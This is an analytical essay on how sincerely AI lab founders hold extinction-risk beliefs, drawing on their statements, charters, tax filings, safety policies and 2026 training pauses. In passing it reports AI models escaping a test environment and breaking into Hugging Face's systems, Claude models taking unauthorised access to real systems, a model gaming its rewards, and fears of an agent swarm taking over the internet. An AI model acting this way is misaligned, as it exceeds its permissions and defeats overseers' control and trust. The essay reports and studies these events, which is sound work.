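Hassabis said much less about extinction in the early years. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, describes him hesitating at a talk in August 2010 before telling the audience he wanted to build AGI. The founders' request for an ethics board when they sold to Google suggests some worry, but his public warnings come mostly from 2023 onwards. That October he compared the risks to climate change and said the world did not have time for the same delay. In 2025 he likened AI to nuclear energy, said it could be "terribly destructive", and called deception by AI systems "incredibly dangerous". In July 2026 he wanted a new organisation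 to set standards (Deutscher, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*, 2026). Two months later he said the details of Amodei's plan needed work but the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026).

The Future of Life Institute found that DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews, but that the company's corporate communications rarely mention them and the leadership of Google, its owner, does not. Someone who read only Google's official texts would therefore think the founders' original worry had gone. At the 2025 AI summit in Paris, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the biggest risk could be missing out, though in 2023 he had told CBS that the downside of AI was that humanity might lose control of it.

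### Altman, Brockman and Sutskever

Altman's statements have changed the most. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He explained that it could wipe people out without being evil, because it might pursue some other goal and not care about them. In a second post he asked governments to regulate its development, with rules that would slow down bad developers and speed up good ones. That June he told an audience that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

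In early 2023 Altman was still talking this way. He described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and in a February post on OpenAI's plans he promised to proceed as if the risks were existential. On 16 May he testified to the Senate and recommended federal licensing and outside audits. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out the sentence from the 2015 blog post and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman's reply was about jobs. Gary Marcus, a psychologist testifying beside him, told the senators that jobs were not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. Altman then said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world". Two weeks later he signed the extinction statement. His belief can hardly have fallen and recovered in that time, so he was clearly softening his language for the audience at the hearing.

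That explanation cannot cover everything that followed, because it went on for too long. In an interview that November, Altman no longer expected humanity to die out and predicted a great future instead. His September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* left out extinction, and the only drawback he specified was disruption to jobs. When a Fox News host later asked him what would happen if the tool decided to take over, he answered that the internet and society were already smarter than any one person, and that people knew how to deal with that as long as no person or company had vastly more power than the others. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, almost the reverse of what he had asked for two years earlier. A month later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he expected the arrival of superintelligence to feel "impressive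 but manageable".

OpenAI's return to public warnings began before the panic of September 2026. In November 2025 it published a statement that treated the risks of superintelligence as potentially catastrophic and raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down. In July 2026, one of its models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that Altman called the incident OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call and said the company should not train or deploy models without a credible argument that people could control them. Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) reports that he also agreed to match Anthropic's promise to let in outside evaluators. In a Bloomberg story carried by Deccan Chronicle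 as *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he said a shift to safety would have a downside but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies.

We can't tell from Altman's public statements whether he followed the evidence or his incentives, because the two changed together. On a charitable reading, he followed the evidence. Chatbots mostly did what people asked between 2023 and 2025, which gave him some reason to relax, and in 2026 a model did something frightening. But it was also easier to raise money and deal with Washington as an optimist in 2025, and harder to be one in September 2026.

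Brockman has said far less about extinction. In May 2023 he, Altman and Sutskever published a post proposing an international agency for superintelligence that would focus on existential risk. In September 2026 Fortune quoted Brockman greeting the company's new model with "Welcome to the AGI era". This doesn't show that his concern has faded, because he could be excited about this model and still fear later ones.

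Sutskever grew more explicit. In July 2023 he and a colleague, Jan Leike, announced a team at OpenAI to work on controlling superintelligence. They warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and admitted that nobody yet had a way to steer it or keep it from going rogue. He left OpenAI in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence, a company that planned to build only a safe superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview he predicted that AI companies would become much more paranoid about safety once their systems began to feel powerful. Ten months later the heads of several of them were asking to slow down. If Sutskever was right about the cause, the companies were calm in 2024 and 2025 more because their models still seemed weak than because the companies had grown.

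### Amodei and Musk

Amodei's record starts before he worked in technology. On 27 October 2013 he took part in a long conversation about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that studied how to keep superintelligent machines safe. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was there, and MIRI later published a 62-page record. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has himself worried about AI for years, describes the conversation in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) as the first time Amodei discussed superintelligence destroying humanity. The record shows that Amodei took the subject seriously when he had no company to promote, but the debate was about how MIRI should spend its time, not how likely extinction was.

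In 2016 Amodei was a researcher at Google, writing for a more sceptical audience. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he co-wrote, said that researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligence. So he was already choosing milder words before he had investors or customers of his own.

By July 2017, when Dario Amodei appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he had moved to OpenAI. "I mainly work on safety," he said. The company's safety team then consisted of Amodei and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join. He feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety as they competed to build AGI first, and he hoped they could cooperate instead. He has held that position since, although he also helped start Anthropic, another company in the race. Anthropic's first funding announcement, in 2021, described large AI systems as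 unpredictable and opaque rather than deadly.

In a 2023 interview Amodei said there was a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. In 2025 he told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Neither phrase means exactly extinction, and two loose estimates are weak evidence of a trend, but they don't suggest a decline. He sounded more optimistic in October 2024, when he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, some 14,000 words on how well things could go, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". A few months later he was again warning of dangers to the lives of millions.

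On 12 September 2026 Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a swarm of AI agents could behave. He feared that such a swarm might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He still thought that pausing had made little sense in 2023, when studying models for alignment risks felt like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If so, his new position reflects a change in the models, not necessarily greater worry in principle. Although he heads the company most closely identified with extinction risk, he opened the essay by explaining that he had worked on AI for twelve years because it could greatly improve human life.

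Musk is the best example of a founder who has kept repeating a belief whatever he did with his companies. In 2014 he called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons and named it humanity's "biggest existential threat". In September 2023 he told senators that there was "some chance – above zero" of AI killing everyone, and the following year he put the chance of AI going bad at 10% to 20%. Over those years he went from backing a nonprofit meant to make AI safer to running one of its competitors. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that he replied to Amodei's essay with "Dario is right" and repeated his comparison with nuclear weapons. He had a commercial reason to be friendly, since *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic rents a great deal of data-centre capacity from him.

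The four founders' agreement in September 2026 is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks. Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's call for caution the day it appeared, and Hassabis had endorsed it by the next day. All four spoke days after Jacob Coxon's resignation had made extinction a subject of national debate. After Amodei's call, the others risked more by staying silent than by agreeing.

### Was OpenAI founded on extinction risk?

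The belief could only fade at OpenAI if it was there to begin with. Two of the most prominent founders had professed it, Musk in 2014 and Altman in the first half of 2015. But in an interview at the launch in December 2015, they mostly described a different danger, the misuse of AI. Musk said the best defence was to put AI in as many hands as possible, so that no small group could have its powers to itself. That is a plan for preventing tyranny. As Alexander objected in an essay the same month, it would do little against a machine that nobody could control, and might make matters worse by giving more people the chance to build one.

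The other founders' beliefs about extinction are harder to determine. The launch announcement by Brockman and Sutskever doesn't mention it. Amodei hired Page Hedley in 2017 as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. In a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Hedley recalled presenting a plan to avert a catastrophic arms race through a coalition of AI laboratories. Hedley said Brockman kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. This is only Hedley's recollection of an argument he lost, but it is consistent with the founders never having fully agreed on the company's purpose.

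So extinction risk was one reason for founding OpenAI. Altman and Musk were the most concerned about it, but even they were also motivated by the fear of one person or company controlling AGI. The founding team was not united by dread, so critics are wrong to contrast today's commercial OpenAI with a team that was. The contrast is fairer for Altman personally, since he wrote the blog post voluntarily.

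### The charge that the warnings serve the companies

Alexander describes three versions of the cynical view. Companies may be advertising their products, since an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. They may want to distract people from present harms such as plagiarism. Or they may want regulatory capture, with rules written so that only a few large, well-connected companies can comply.

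The regulatory version is the most serious. Suppose, with invented figures, that mandatory tests and evaluators cost every developer $100 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would pay 0.2% of its revenue. A startup with $50 million in revenue would owe twice its revenue, and a group that releases its models for free might be unable to pay. The large company gains from the rule even if the rule does nothing for safety. A slowdown can similarly benefit whoever is ahead by giving them more time to sell the best product.

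Several critics saw this in Amodei's essay. According to Berkowitz, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was arguing for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power with Anthropic. Matthew Petti argued in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) that fear of superintelligence was making AI less transparent and more consolidated. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) called Amodei's remedies "relatively toothless" and found no substantive sign that Anthropic was reining in its own models. Amodei also wanted an American antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is consistent with the critics' suspicions.

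The charge is harder to answer when it doesn't include an accusation of lying, as in Karpf's (2026) *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf, who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says. But he also describes Amodei as "not worried enough to delay going public" when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and would be open to revision if they got in its way. Amodei wants the government to require tests that Anthropic already runs, and he wants evaluators to work in the company's offices. Karpf expects that evaluators who earn far less than the engineers beside them will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and that the money to pay them as much would come from people invested in the company. He thinks bank supervisors can resist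 this pull because they have legal backing and can threaten heavy fines.

This is a good argument against letting Amodei write the rules, but a weaker one about how much he fears extinction. If he thinks a careful company must stay at the front of the field, he needs investors' money and would list shares even if he were sincere. Anthropic's executives also asked for more than Karpf's summary implies. Its policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a national law with the power to block unsafe models, including Anthropic's own. Still, someone whose belief was self-serving could easily say all of this.

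### Replies to the charge

Alexander's first reply is that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, Yoshua Bengio turned to campaigning the same year, and many academic researchers say in surveys that there is a real chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning with Hinton and Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and isn't worried. Alexander also points to people who left the companies and kept warning. One of his examples, Christiano, left OpenAI in 2021 but returned in September 2026 to join its board and safety committee, according to Axios.

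AI companies are very unlikely to have invented the danger to sell software, because people outside the companies fear it too. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the claim of a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", because the concerns went back decades. He acknowledged in the same testimony, published by openparliament.ca, that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. Executives can use even a real danger to sell products, and we can't infer Altman's sincerity from Hinton's.

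His second reply is that the leaders issued the same warnings before they had companies to promote. This is largely right for Amodei, Legg and Musk. It is less clear for Altman, who gave his warning before OpenAI existed but in the year he was putting the company together, and softened it once the company was established. His Senate testimony doesn't quite fit the explanation that he used extinction to attract money and researchers, then dropped it when it became a nuisance. OpenAI was much larger in 2025 than in 2023 and could better afford licensing, so if Altman had been seeking regulatory capture he would have kept pushing for government approval, but in 2025 he came out against it.

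Alexander's last reply is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb", since talk of extinction attracts the attention of people who can shut a company down. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders was already proposing to ban superintelligence, and President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (2026). Axios compared Hubinger's warning to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Few companies would choose to advertise that way. But clever people often adopt foolish strategies, and a message that would ruin an airline may impress an investor who wants a stake in the most powerful technology in history.

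Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who writes about AI, tested the same idea in December 2024 by looking at what other technology executives said. If talk of extinction were good for business, the largest companies should have taken it up. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, and nearly all had gained from the AI boom. Musk was the only one of their leaders he found saying plainly that AI threatened humanity's existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Jeff Bezos thought the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, compared AI to a microwave oven. There were exceptions among less senior executives, such as Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who signed the 2023 statement.

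Lovely also cites Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which says that Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in 2014, hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg, a very successful businessman, privately treated talk of extinction as bad for the industry because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm.

The comparison is imperfect. Microsoft and Amazon had established products and nothing to gain from frightening their customers, while OpenAI and Anthropic began as small companies that needed to attract researchers who cared about the risk. Warnings might therefore help a new company more than an established one. But in that case they should become less useful as the company grows, and Amodei gave one of his strongest warnings weeks before selling shares to the public. A cynic therefore needs separate explanations for Altman's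 softening as OpenAI grew and Amodei's alarm when Anthropic was largest.

### What an early warning can prove

Early statements are stronger evidence of belief because fewer people had a reason to fake them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of people who believed in extinction risk in 2013 would have spent hours discussing it on the record, but only 1% of nonbelievers would have. An observer who started at even odds and then read such a discussion should be about 95% confident that the speaker believed in the risk, since believers were 20 times as likely to have such a discussion. Now suppose that in September 2026, 90% of chief executives who believed in the risk would warn the public, and so would 60% of those who didn't, because of the pressure and the possible advantage. If the same observer started at even odds and heard a warning, their confidence should rise only to 60%.

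By this reasoning, the 2013 conversation is better evidence about Amodei than his 2026 essay, though the essay is far more alarming. As evidence, Altman's blog post falls in between. He wrote it before OpenAI existed, but he already ran Y Combinator, a leading investor in startups, and could expect powerful people to read it.

Beliefs can also change over thirteen years. Someone who feared extinction in 2013 might have lost the fear by 2020 but kept repeating the warnings because the company's staff and reputation had come to depend on them. Early statements can't rule this out. The sincerity of a founder who repeats old warnings word for word, as Musk does, is no easier to judge than that of one who revises them.

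They are even weaker evidence about motive, because anyone who took superintelligence seriously early had reason both to fear it and to invest in it. Anna and Ben, the two invented engineers who both believed in the danger, could each have sat in the room with Yudkowsky in 2013. Anna would later start a company to reduce the risk, and Ben would start one because he had noticed before most people how valuable the technology would be.

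## What the companies committed to in writing, and what they kept

Founders can adjust their warnings about extinction risk to suit each audience. Tax returns, charters and safety policies are harder to adjust this way, because outsiders can compare dated versions. But lawyers and committees write these documents, so a changed sentence may reflect a new legal structure or a new view of competitors rather than a new view of the risk.

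### OpenAI's mission in its tax returns

OpenAI began as a charity, and American charities describe their mission each year in a tax return called Form 990. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares the wording in OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024.

| Tax year | Wording | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | "help the world build safe AI technology"; "openly share our plans and capabilities" | — |
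| 2018–2019 | "help the world build safe AI technology" | Drops the promise to share openly |
| 2020 | "OpenAI believes" | Replaces "We think" |
| 2021 | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | OpenAI will now build the technology itself |
| 2022–2023 | AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Adds "safely" |
| 2024 | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | Drops "safely", "safe" and the phrase about financial return |

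OpenAI's stated mission included the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" every year through 2023. Both that phrase and "safely benefits humanity" appear in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, which Altman signed in November 2024. In the 2024 return, which he signed on 17 November 2025, OpenAI cut the mission to a single sentence containing neither phrase.

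The wording Gioino lists includes "safely" only from OpenAI's return for 2022, the year it launched ChatGPT, although Gioino writes that the word was in every earlier return. It is hard to believe that OpenAI's fear of extinction grew just as it became a consumer business and vanished two years later, so adding and removing the word probably didn't reflect changes in that fear. None of the versions mentions extinction or loss of control.

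Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who first noticed the missing word, connected it to OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The restructuring let investors own ordinary shares with no cap on their profits and left the nonprofit foundation with 26% of the company. Ebrahim thinks the changes "explicitly signal that OpenAI is making its profits a higher priority" than safety. He also argues that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if their mission doesn't mention it. His second argument is better because it doesn't depend on knowing what anyone at OpenAI thinks. The deletion of the phrase about financial return supports Ebrahim more than the missing word does. But by 2025 OpenAI had investors who expected a return, so deleting the phrase also made the form more accurate.

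Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that it "rephrased" the mission and still planned to achieve it "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". The documents partly support this. The new sentence is almost word for word the mission in the OpenAI Charter, the company's April 2018 statement of principles. Elsewhere in the same 2024 return, OpenAI still refers to building AI "that safely benefits humanity" and describes a new Safety and Security Committee. The nonprofit filing the return had one employee that year, so its wording is weak evidence of what the thousands of people who worked for the company it controlled believed.

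The restructuring also added a safety rule with more legal force than a line on a tax form, though someone would still have to enforce it. Before allowing the restructuring, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, required that the company's directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security.

### The Charter's promise to stop competing

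The Charter goes further than any of the tax returns. In it, OpenAI worried about a race to AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions" and promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of that project succeeding within two years.

OpenAI has never acted on this promise. Anthropic presents itself as the kind of project it describes, yet the two companies are fierce rivals. OpenAI can answer that Anthropic doesn't share its values or isn't close enough to AGI. The Charter leaves both judgements to OpenAI, so the company can leave the promise on its website without giving anything up.

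In the Charter, OpenAI also said it expected to publish less of its research because of safety and security concerns. This may explain why the promise of openness disappeared from the tax return for the same year. In 2019 OpenAI initially withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model over "malicious applications", according to the newsletter *818 OpenAI paces the frontier*. Secrecy was also good for business, so the removal of the promise could reflect commercial interest, greater fear of the technology, or both.

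### Anthropic's purpose and its promise to pause

Anthropic is not a charity and files no Form 990, so Willison (2026) looked at the incorporation papers it filed in Delaware. In 2021 they gave its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions changed the aim to "the long term benefit of humanity", and Anthropic kept that wording almost unchanged in its 2026 share prospectus. Neither wording includes the word "safe". If the missing "safely" in OpenAI's mission statement proved that OpenAI had lost its belief in extinction risk, the same reasoning would imply that Anthropic, founded by people who left OpenAI over safety, never had that belief.

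Anthropic wrote its concern about catastrophe into its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. The more dangerous a model's abilities, the stricter the safeguards Anthropic must have against its misuse and theft. If Anthropic could not meet these requirements as fast as its models became more capable, it would have to pause training or delay release.

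| Version | Date | Dropped or loosened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | — | Safety levels, and a pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Some numerical limits, in favour of more qualitative ones | Capability thresholds, each tied to required safeguards |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | — | A further threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Protection of models against sophisticated insiders at the third level | — |
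| 3.0 | February 2026 | The pledge to halt development if safety measures fall behind | Regular risk reports and a public safety roadmap |

Many people took the first version of Anthropic's policy as a firm promise. The newsletter essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites a critic who recalled employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". The essay argues that the policy's rules only implied a pause. Anthropic had also reserved the right, from the start, to revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them. After version 2.0, SaferAI, an independent group that grades developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9.

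Anthropic kept some of its promises. In May 2025 it applied the third level's stricter safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But days earlier it had relaxed the rule about insiders, which made the standard easier to meet.

The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic removed its commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports the company's reasoning that if one developer stopped while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world might be less safe. Anthropic had hoped the industry would reach a consensus on the risks, but no consensus emerged.

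Some critics thought the commitments had been too vague even before this. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an earlier statement of Anthropic's views, in which the company promised to "sound the alarm" if the evidence suggested that alignment was very hard. The essay found no clear account of how Anthropic would ever decide to stop scaling up its models. The criticism is sound, because a promise to stop means little if nobody has said what evidence would trigger it.

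### The trust and the prospectus

Anthropic also tried to protect its purpose through its governance. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. In the prospectus, Anthropic gives the trustees' fields as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Before listing its shares, the company gave its seven founders a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

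Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders will run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a competent governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, recent hires' beliefs matter for another reason. A large majority of employees joined after 2023, and their votes could help decide whether a safety objection stands in a dispute between the founders and the trust.

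Anthropic discusses catastrophe much more explicitly in its prospectus than in its statement of purpose. Nolan notes that the company acknowledges concern about existential risk even "within our organization". Anthropic also warns that misaligned systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale", and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are as they get better at concealing their aims. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the prospectus of Meta, then called Facebook.

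Mills also quotes a warning in the 2026 prospectus that the models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. The 2023 policy described much the same danger, but it would have required Anthropic to pause if that happened, whereas the prospectus treats it as a risk that investors accept when they buy shares.

### What DeepMind asked of Google

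When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they asked for an ethics board and a ban on military use of their technology. Hodson reported that a separate agreement would put any AGI that DeepMind built under the board's control. Google never published the names of the board's members, and no outsider has been able to show that the board constrained anything.

DeepMind's founders also spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended those talks and that a review council made up largely of Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the new principles.

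DeepMind has kept safety teams and published a safety framework, so it didn't give up on safety. But its founders didn't get their main demand, outside control over the most dangerous systems. That is better evidence of Google's bargaining power than of the founders' beliefs. They asked for this control before warnings about extinction had any obvious marketing value, which is some evidence that they were sincere in 2014.

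### Teams that OpenAI created and closed

In July 2023, Sutskever and Leike announced OpenAI's Superalignment team, which they would lead, to work on controlling superintelligence. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned, and moved the remaining members to other groups. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power.

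OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so even if it had kept the promise, that amount would have become a smaller share of its total as the total grew. If the total had tripled every year, a rate invented for illustration, the share would have fallen to 6.7% after one year and 2.2% after two. OpenAI hadn't promised to always devote a fifth of its computing power to preventing extinction, though a reader in 2023 could easily have thought it had.

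The broken promise is stronger evidence than the missing word "safely", because it involved something scarce that other teams wanted. It suggests that by 2024 the fear of losing control of superintelligence counted for less in OpenAI's decisions than training and selling models. Executives may still have believed in the danger but thought it was further off, or that Sutskever and Leike's approach wouldn't work.

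OpenAI set up a mission alignment team under Joshua Achiam in September 2024 and closed it in February 2026. It called the closure a routine reorganisation and made Achiam its chief futurist. The team's six or seven members had explained the company's mission to employees and the public. Despite the team's name, they didn't do technical alignment research, so the closure took little away from safety research. But it may have affected how newcomers learn what the company is for, which is the main defence against dilution in Harrison and Carroll's model.

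### The pauses of 2026

Half a year later, both companies slowed some of their most valuable work. OpenAI went first, after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems and early tests suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused its latest models' reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model tries things and receives rewards for success. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. *818 OpenAI paces the frontier* describes this as the first time OpenAI had announced limits on training, rather than delaying a release.

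OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but didn't give a total. Its new monitoring alone takes computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites outside estimates that investigating the break-in used $4 million to $15 million of computing power, which is very little for a company this size. The delay to the largest run probably cost much more, but OpenAI kept working on customer products, and Altman implied that Astra's release might not be affected.

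At that point Anthropic seemed the less cautious of the two. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that days earlier Anthropic had said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests.

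Anthropic also described steps it took before those incidents. In February it threw away three days of training after a model began gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise) for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. That spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features. These steps are better evidence of caution than the August pause, because no public scandal had forced them. They are still weak evidence of a fear of extinction, since a model that cheats on its tasks is also a worse product, and the theft of a model would badly hurt the business.

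Outsiders gave the August pauses a mixed reception. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping, and that Anthropic had already resumed most of the work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, thought the two were competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing enough to lose customers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

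Anthropic's next step is harder to explain as damage control. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said the delay was not a response to any particular incident. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees away from work on making models more capable, partly to alignment.

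Anthropic's six-week delay could be expensive. Mowshowitz puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. Assuming for illustration that the new model would raise revenue by a tenth, six weeks without it would cost about $0.8 billion. A critic could point out that Amodei announced the delay eleven days after the company's stock-market debut, when it already had the $81 billion from the sale. But by then he had public shareholders to answer to, and they could sell if a rival took the lead.

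The six-week delay also shows that Anthropic will sometimes slow down on its own, contrary to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. Amodei still rejects a full stop. He wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That is close to the pledge Anthropic removed in February, but it depends on the beliefs of the company's leaders rather than on a written rule.

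### Why promises and beliefs can part ways

Anthropic's explanation for dropping its pledge can be made precise. Let *m* be the chance that rivals would match a pause. A matched pause lowers the risk of extinction by *a*, and an unmatched pause raises it by *b*, because less careful companies take the lead. Pausing then lowers the expected risk only if

*m* × *a* > (1 − *m*) × *b*.

Suppose pausing lowers the risk by 4 percentage points if rivals follow (*a*) and raises it by 1 point if they don't (*b*). If a company thinks there is a 50% chance that rivals will follow, pausing lowers the risk by 1.5 points on average. If it later decides the chance is only 10%, pausing raises the risk by 0.5 points on average. Executives who put the chance of extinction at 20% throughout could therefore be sincere both when they made the pledge in 2023 and when they dropped it in 2026.

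The same argument would suit executives who cared only about revenue, but later events allow a partial check. By September 2026 OpenAI had paused some training, and the heads of rival companies had endorsed a slowdown, so *m* had presumably risen. If Anthropic meant what it said in February, it should have become more willing to bind itself, and to some extent it has. In his November essay, Amodei asked for a law that would block companies from training or deploying models past certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This would restore the old pledge for everyone, which a sincere company should want by the February argument. It would have been more convincing if Anthropic had also promised to restore its own pledge once named rivals adopted one.

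Beliefs can also fade while the wording stays the same. Anthropic has kept essentially the same statement of purpose while growing to more than 5,000 employees, and the statement would probably be the same if most of them dismissed the risk of extinction. Deleting a familiar sentence draws attention, as OpenAI found, so leaders who no longer believe in a promise have good reason to leave it in place and ignore it.

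Rules can also outlast belief, as Selznick hoped. After its freeze in April, Anthropic required staff to have every repaired training environment recertified before using it. Dev, the invented engineer who joined for the shares, has to follow that rule just as Anna does.

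## Private letters, diaries and testimony released in court

Founders' emails to each other and private diaries can come closer to showing what they believe than charters and prospectuses, which companies write for outsiders. The public can read some of the emails and diaries of OpenAI's founders because Musk sued the company, Altman and Brockman in 2024, and lawyers on both sides submitted years of old messages to a federal court in Oakland, California. The case went to trial in April and May 2026.

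Musk accused the two men of insincerity as well as broken promises. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) summarised his allegation that they lured him into funding OpenAI while pretending to share his concern. The trial was mostly about whether they had betrayed the nonprofit, so the published messages are more about control and money than extinction.

### Why private records count for more, and how they mislead

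Brockman had little reason to pretend in his own notes in 2017. If he wrote there that he feared AI or wanted to be rich, he probably meant it. Embarrassing lines are especially good evidence, because few people invent bad motives for themselves.

But lawyers choose which lines the public sees. Suppose a founder writes 1,000 diary entries, 200 about the danger of AI and 20 about getting rich. A lawyer who wants to prove greed will show the jury the 20, and newspaper readers may think the founder cared only about money. Musk sued over a nonprofit and its money, so neither side had much reason to search Brockman's diary for thoughts on extinction. The lack of such thoughts in the published entries is therefore weak evidence that he had none.

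Emails are also written for an audience, even if only one person. Many of the released emails went to Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million. On a call in September 2017, Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that they must not "lose moral high ground". Four months later, Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground". Brockman may well have agreed with Musk, but he was also repeating a donor's phrase back to him.

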